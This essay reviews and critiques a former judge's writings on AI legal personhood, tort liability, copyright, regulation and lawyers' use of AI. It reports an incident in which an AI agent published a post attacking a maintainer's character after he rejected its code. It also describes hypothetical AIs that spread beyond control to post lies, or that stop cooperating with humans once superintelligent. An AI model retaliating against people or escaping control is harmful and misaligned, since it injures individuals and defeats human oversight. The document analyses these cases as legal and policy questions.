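In the Yale essay, Forrest imagines someone asking a court to declare that an AI has rights. An AI without legal status cannot sign a power of attorney, so she considers who could sue on its behalf. Its supporters could put it in a limited liability company, but the AI would then be an asset of the company, and any remedy would belong to the company. An organization made up of AI tools might sue, though it is hard to see how tools without legal status could validly form one.

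Her most practical suggestion is a guardian ad litem, whom a court appoints to represent a child or someone else who cannot represent themselves. Courts have resisted similar arrangements for animals. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit rejected a copyright suit that an animal rights group brought on behalf of Naruto, a monkey who photographed himself. But the judges reluctantly accepted that, under their court's precedent, the Constitution did not prevent an animal from suing.

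The AI's lawyers would then claim equal protection. Forrest argues that the word "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment already covers corporations, and that nothing stops a court from extending it to AI without waiting for a legislature. But the amendment restricts states, and the Supreme Court held in 1883 that it does not reach private discrimination. It would therefore give an AI no claim against the company that owns it, although the relationship between an AI and its owner was the one that troubled Forrest at Fordham.

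The Thirteenth Amendment binds private owners, and its ban on slavery and involuntary servitude does not contain the word "person". Forrest does not propose using it. An animal rights group sued under it in 2011 on behalf of five orcas at SeaWorld, but a federal judge dismissed the suit because he thought the amendment protected only human beings.

An AI that became a legal person could challenge a state law on equal protection grounds, but personhood alone would not be enough to win. The state usually needs only a rational reason for a law, unless the law classifies people by a trait such as race or sex or burdens a fundamental right. Keeping a dangerous AI under control would easily count as a rational reason.

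Forrest finds both help and trouble in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), in which the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. It helps, in her view, because the Court let states decide when personhood begins, without requiring any level of development or awareness. She reads too much into the case. The majority said it took no view on whether or when a fetus has the rights of a born person. It let states restrict abortion, which they can do without calling a fetus a person.

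The problem, Forrest says, is that the Court made clear it wanted to limit equal protection, but the passage she cites is about due process. In that passage, the Court required that rights not mentioned in the Constitution be "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition." It addressed equal protection separately and briefly, reasoning that restricting abortion is not in itself sex discrimination. Forrest also lists *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a due process case, as a success of equal protection.

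A history test would defeat almost any due process claim to a new right for software, but an equal protection claim does not have to pass that test. On this point, Forrest's chosen approach is stronger than she thinks.

Forrest gives trial judges a large role in such cases. The AI's lawyers would probably ask for a court order instead of damages, so a judge would decide without a jury. Appeals courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, such as whether an AI is aware of itself. But they owe no deference on whether "person" in the Constitution includes AI, and that question would probably decide the case.

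Forrest also suggests that AI develops so fast that a case might be moot before it reached the Supreme Court, which would make trial judges' decisions more influential than usual. This seems doubtful, because one trial judge's decision does not bind another, and appeals courts often set aside decisions in cases that have become moot.

Even if the AI won, Forrest would not give it every right that people have. In the Fordham essay, she worries that changing an AI's code could count as a seizure and so might require a warrant. That requirement would apply to the government but not to developers, because the Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies. She also doubts that an AI should have full freedom of speech, since it could spread conspiracy theories everywhere at once and would soon use language better than people do. These worries are sensible, but corporations are an awkward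 model for limiting an AI's rights, because the Supreme Court protected their political spending in 2010 despite similar fears about their influence.

### The case against AI personhood

Forrest gives the AI's opponents a fairly thin case. In her imagined courtroom, they argue that personhood is for persons, that corporations have it for economic reasons, and that past expansions of rights at least concerned human beings. They could say much more. A company could train a model to plead for its freedom, or never to mention it, so the AI's own testimony would be weak evidence. Software is also easy to copy, and a court would have to decide whether a million running copies of a model were one plaintiff or a million. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that companies could use artificial persons to escape liability, since the artificial persons might have nothing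 to pay with.

Forrest partly anticipates the last objection. She acknowledges that corporate personhood protects owners but leaves everyone else worse off, and she would at first trace harm back to human beings even if a sentient AI had acted on purpose. To the other objections she would probably reply that personhood comes in degrees, and that denying it to a self-aware AI would be "ethically troublesome". But legislators could protect an AI without making it a person. Forrest could have taken that option more seriously, since laws against cruelty to animals already work this way and she has the AI's own lawyers cite them.

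At least three states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have denied AI personhood, declared it nonsentient and barred it from marrying. A state cannot change what "person" means in the federal Constitution, so these laws would not end the case Forrest imagines. They might even help bring that case to court, because each is a state law that treats AI worse than corporations. But Forrest expects judges to respond to changing social expectations, and these legislators have moved away from her position.

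### From rights to a social contract

By 2025 Forrest had begun to doubt that she was asking the right question. In an episode Paul, Weiss released on October 2, 2025, she discussed superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. She said people would not be "bestowing rights on AI in some benevolent way" but would have to work out with it how to live together. She had hinted at this at the end of the Yale essay, where she warned that people who treat AI as property may find themselves "on the receiving end of the same logic" if it becomes more powerful than they are.

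She now says that people can still choose whether to grant rights to an AI that is conscious but not superintelligent, but that they may have to negotiate with a superintelligent AI whether or not it is conscious.

Forrest and Zimmerman's 2026 book addresses whether a sentient AI should have rights. According to the publisher's description, they argue that an AI can be superintelligent without being conscious, but that consciousness might help in reaching a contract based on "mutual respect, rights and obligations". The book was on sale by July 31, when Forrest recorded Paul, Weiss' *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Road to Superintelligence*, but it seems to have no published reviews yet.

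A social contract needs parties with a reason to cooperate. Thomas Hobbes thought people had this reason because even the weakest could kill the strongest. David Hume argued in 1751 that if we lived among rational creatures too weak to resist us, we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. If AI became superintelligent, people would be in the position of Hume's weaker creatures.

Forrest said on the podcast that people had never felt compelled to include animals in their social contract, and that a superintelligent AI might feel no more compelled to include people in its own. It might cooperate while it needed human help, and then stop. She explains well why people would want a contract, but not why the AI would keep it.

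Her 2021 book relied on Rawls's version of the social contract, which protects the weak because people choose the rules without knowing who they will be. Such a contract would help only if the AI cared about fairness. Developers might be able to train it to care, and Anthropic's researchers can already influence Claude's decisions by changing what appears in its workspace. But an AI's agreement to people's terms means little if those people can decide what it wants.

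## Liability, regulation and lawyers' use of AI

Forrest expects courts to spend years on cases about harm caused by AI before anyone asks them to protect an AI. In the Yale essay, she arranges these cases by how hard it is to trace the harm to a human decision. She wants judges to start with tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on when people must pay for injuring others.

### Tracing harm to people

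Forrest's easiest case is a badly programmed tool that causes a malfunction on an assembly line. She would apply negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The company using the tool would pay, and could then try to recover the money from whoever designed or programmed it. For hazardous uses, such as an attack drone that misses its target, she suggests strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove carelessness. She also mentions vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong. Under this rule, a company that deployed an AI might owe more if it was closely involved or knew about the danger.

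An AI can also drift from its original purpose without anyone intending it. Forrest thinks courts could treat drift as a known hazard and hold a company negligent for failing to guard against it. She has since advised companies, in Paul, Weiss' *Hot Week in AI Safety Developments*, to retest their models periodically for this reason.

Liability is harder to assign when an AI causes harm with an ability that nobody taught it, because there may be no design decision to blame. For these cases, Forrest turns to agency law, which determines when someone is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf. If a court regarded the AI as the agent of the company or university that owned it, the owner would usually pay.

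Forrest uses the term *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", for acts that the AI's designer, seller and user never intended. She says a company is not responsible for an employee who exceeds their authority, though the employee may be. With an AI there is no human employee to sue, so she would hold the person closest in the chain of causation responsible, on the theory that this person had assumed the risk of the AI acting on its own.

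### Acts outside an agent's authority

Forrest's account of unauthorized acts does not match modern law. *Ultra vires* mainly concerns the corporation's own powers, and statutes largely prevent companies from using it to escape their obligations. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer had forbidden them. A delivery company cannot avoid liability for a crash by showing that it told its drivers not to speed, but it has a much better defense if the driver had left his route for a personal errand.

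Her footnotes also provide little support. She cites a 1927 article for the rule that companies escape liability. She supports her claim that the employee is personally liable with a legal encyclopedia that states nearly the opposite, that officers acting in good faith are generally not liable for a company's *ultra vires* debts.

Correcting the mistake makes it easier to hold companies responsible, but only if an AI can be an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, requires an agent to be a person and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, an AI has no authority to exceed, so its unauthorized act is a malfunction. Some scholars would still apply agency law to AI by analogy, an approach that Frazier and Lior (2025) discuss in *The Legal Maze of AI Liability*.

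Assumption of risk is also an odd choice, because it is normally a defense against a claim by an injured person who accepted a danger, such as a skier who falls on an icy slope. Forrest uses it against the person who created the danger, which is closer to strict liability.

The person closest in the chain may also be the wrong one to bear the loss. If a customer lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, shop with their bank card, the customer is probably the person closest to a mistaken purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, has warned that the federal limit on customers' losses from unauthorized payments may not protect those who have given an agent their card.

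### An AI that nobody can trace

Forrest's most difficult example is an AI spread over many unrelated computers, with no single off switch. It posts false and damaging messages on X and Facebook, and people sue over them. The computers' owners may not know the AI is there, since it could have got in like a virus. A court would have to work out who designed the AI and when it became able to spread and act independently. Forrest admits that there might not be enough evidence to settle this, even by the civil standard of more likely than not. The platforms probably would not pay either, because federal law generally protects them from liability for what others post.

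One solution she considers would require everyone who deploys AI publicly, or on an internet-connected computer, to register it and buy something like no-fault car insurance. Victims could then collect from a common pool without identifying the culprit. But she worries that developers would become reckless if the pool paid for their mistakes, and that the money might run out. Insurers could discourage recklessness by charging more for riskier systems, but this would not affect developers who never registered theirs.

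Forrest's alternative comes from asbestos litigation, in which plaintiffs sue every possible defendant and a formula divides the damages. The choice of formula would matter a great deal. Suppose the damages are $1 million and each company pays according to how many copies of its AI are running. A careful company with 60 percent of the copies would owe $600,000, even if a smaller rival's poor security had let the AI escape. Dividing damages by share is easier to justify for asbestos makers, because they had all sold the same dangerous material.

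Even if the AI were sentient and posted the lies on purpose, Forrest thinks courts should at first look for a responsible human. She considers the harm foreseeable because people already know that AI may act on its own, and she thinks that creating such a system makes its creators responsible for the harm.

Foreseeability helps Forrest's argument. A developer might argue that the AI's deliberate act broke the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the injury, as a person's deliberate act sometimes does. That defense is weak if the act was the danger the developer should have guarded against. But foreseeability is not enough to prove negligence. Carmakers can foresee crashes but are not liable for all of them. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would not be negligent, so Forrest needs strict liability if she wants creating the AI to be enough to make a developer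 liable.

Forrest predicted in 2024 that AI would do things nobody intended "within the next few years", and this happened less than two years later. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking his motives and character. Its operator later came forward anonymously and said they had not told it to do this. If that is true, Forrest's approach gives a sensible answer, since the operator had let the agent run with little supervision. The practical obstacle was identifying the operator, and the registration scheme she considered might have helped.

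Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would give AI agents formal duties to their users, according to the July 2026 episode notes from Paul, Weiss. It would have done less for Shambaugh, who was not using the agent, than Forrest's tort doctrines, which also protect strangers. Strangers may need that protection most because they never agreed to deal with an AI.

### *Waking Up With AI*

Forrest now comments on AI mostly through *Waking Up With AI*, her firm's weekly podcast. She started it in March 2024 with Anna Gressel, another lawyer at the firm. Forrest presented several episodes alone in September and October 2025, and Scott Caravello was her co-host by December. Gressel said an episode should last about as long as it takes to drink a cup of coffee, but some 2026 episodes last nearly half an hour. The hosts joke about dogs, weddings and basketball, and they explain legal terms because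 many listeners are not lawyers.

The podcast also promotes the firm. Its page carries the notice "This web site contains attorney advertising", but New York's ethics rules require Paul, Weiss to include it, so the notice alone is weak evidence. A better reason for caution is that an opponent could quote Forrest's opinions against one of her clients, which may be partly why she explains the news more often than she judges it.

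In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Forrest read out parts of the plan in Paul, Weiss' *The Race to Regulate AI in America*. She said she had been thinking about federal preemption, the overriding of state law, "for some time", but did not say whether she supported it. She and Caravello also described a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, and Forrest did not take a side on that either.

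She was more direct that June, after Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed limited-liability companies run entirely by AI. In Paul, Weiss' *The Personhood Predicament*, Forrest said that making AI a legal person now "would be premature", but that a permanent ban was unnecessary. She preferred to "wait and see", partly because lawsuits against AI developers were only beginning. She also pointed out that a corporation could own nothing but an AI model and act through it, which might get around state laws that deny AI personhood.

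Waiting on personhood makes sense, since existing law can already hold people responsible in most cases. The case for waiting is less convincing for the untraceable AI in the Yale essay, because registration and insurance can only help if governments set them up before the harm occurs.

### Copyright

Forrest cites Stephen Thaler's patent case as his copyright case. She also wrongly says that his machine DABUS made *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture he wanted to copyright. DABUS was the machine Thaler had named as the inventor in two patent applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the appeals court held that the Patent Act requires a human inventor, according to Justia.

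The picture came from a system Thaler called the "Creativity Machine", according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). In the copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in another case. The confusion does not affect Forrest's main point, because both courts were interpreting statutes and neither had to decide whether AI could be a legal person.

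On the podcast she has paid more attention to whether companies may train AI on copyrighted books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for copying their books. Anthropic's defense was fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending mainly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Judge William Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025 that the training was fair use, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). He also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, but not to keep about seven million pirated copies in a permanent library.

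Most of Paul, Weiss' *Checking in on Fair Use in the Summer of 2025* (2025) summarizes this ruling. Forrest thought, with good reason, that it depended heavily on the facts. The authors had not complained that Claude reproduced their books, and Alsup said his analysis might be different if it had. She also noticed some tension with an earlier case against the company Ross, in which the court had recognized a possible market for licensing works to train AI, whereas Alsup held that authors were not entitled to such a market.

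Alsup had accepted that Claude essentially memorized the books. Forrest said many people would cite research showing that memorization had been "eliminated". That claim was already doubtful, because A. Feder Cooper and colleagues had reported in May 2025 that one of Meta's Llama models had memorized much of the first Harry Potter book.

Anthropic settled that summer, after Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of a much larger group. The settlement was for $1.5 billion, according to the National Press Foundation. Before the terms were public, Forrest told listeners that it would not necessarily set a precedent for other cases. She was right, because a settlement does not bind other courts and this one concerned pirated copies. But in the same episode she wrongly said that Alsup had rejected fair use for library copies not used in training. In July she had correctly explained that he distinguished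 between books Anthropic had paid for and books it had not. She did not say in either episode whether she thought training on copyrighted books should be legal.

### Generative AI in legal work

Forrest has firmer opinions about how lawyers should use AI. By July 2025 many judges had issued orders on AI use because lawyers kept filing briefs that cited invented cases. She said lawyers did not seem to be taking the warnings seriously, according to Paul, Weiss' *Attorneys Shouldn't Rely Solely on AI for Case Citations* (2025). She also saw an older problem behind this one, that lawyers cite material they have not read carefully. When she was a judge, her clerks would sometimes look up a quoted deposition and find that the witness had said something else.

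She gives expert witnesses the same advice. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a 2025 case about Minnesota's law on deepfakes, an expert on misinformation filed a statement with citations that AI had made up. "You've got to check," Forrest said in Paul, Weiss' *Spring 2025* (2025), and called AI a starting point at best.

Forrest's most pointed criticism of a court was of a ruling by her former colleague Jed Rakoff. Bradley Heppner, whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of $150 million, had used the public version of Claude to think through his defense. The government found 31 of the resulting documents. Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps conversations with a lawyer confidential, and work product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected both claims in February 2026. He reasoned that Claude was not a lawyer, that its terms of service did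 not guarantee confidentiality, and that no lawyer had told Heppner to use it.

Forrest questioned whether material must be prepared on a lawyer's instructions to be protected. In Paul, Weiss' *AI Tools, Privilege, and Work Product*, she read out the federal rule, which protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative". She thought this suggested that people can create protected material on their own. A federal court in Michigan relied on the same rule that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco* to protect the ChatGPT conversations of a woman who was representing herself.

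Forrest reads the rule well, but it applies to civil cases and Heppner's was criminal. The criminal rules also protect documents "made by the defendant", which supports her view. But that protection limits what a defendant has to hand over to prosecutors, and agents had searched Heppner's computer under a warrant. Forrest's advice to clients avoids the problem. She tells them to use a business version of the AI with confidentiality terms, preferably at a lawyer's direction, and to keep secrets out of public tools.

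Forrest is less certain about using a chatbot's answers as evidence. Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Suppose a company acts on its chatbot's answer and someone sues. Forrest explains that the answer is not hearsay if the plaintiff only wants to show that the chatbot gave it. If the plaintiff wants to prove that the answer is true, Forrest thinks it might qualify as a regular business record or as an admission by the company, though she could argue either side on whether it is an admission.

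She and Gressel overlooked a simpler solution. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a hearsay statement, so some courts have held that a machine's output is not hearsay. Judges must then consider whether the machine is reliable. In 2025 the federal judiciary proposed testing machine-generated evidence much as courts test expert witnesses, but officials are now close to shelving their work on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.
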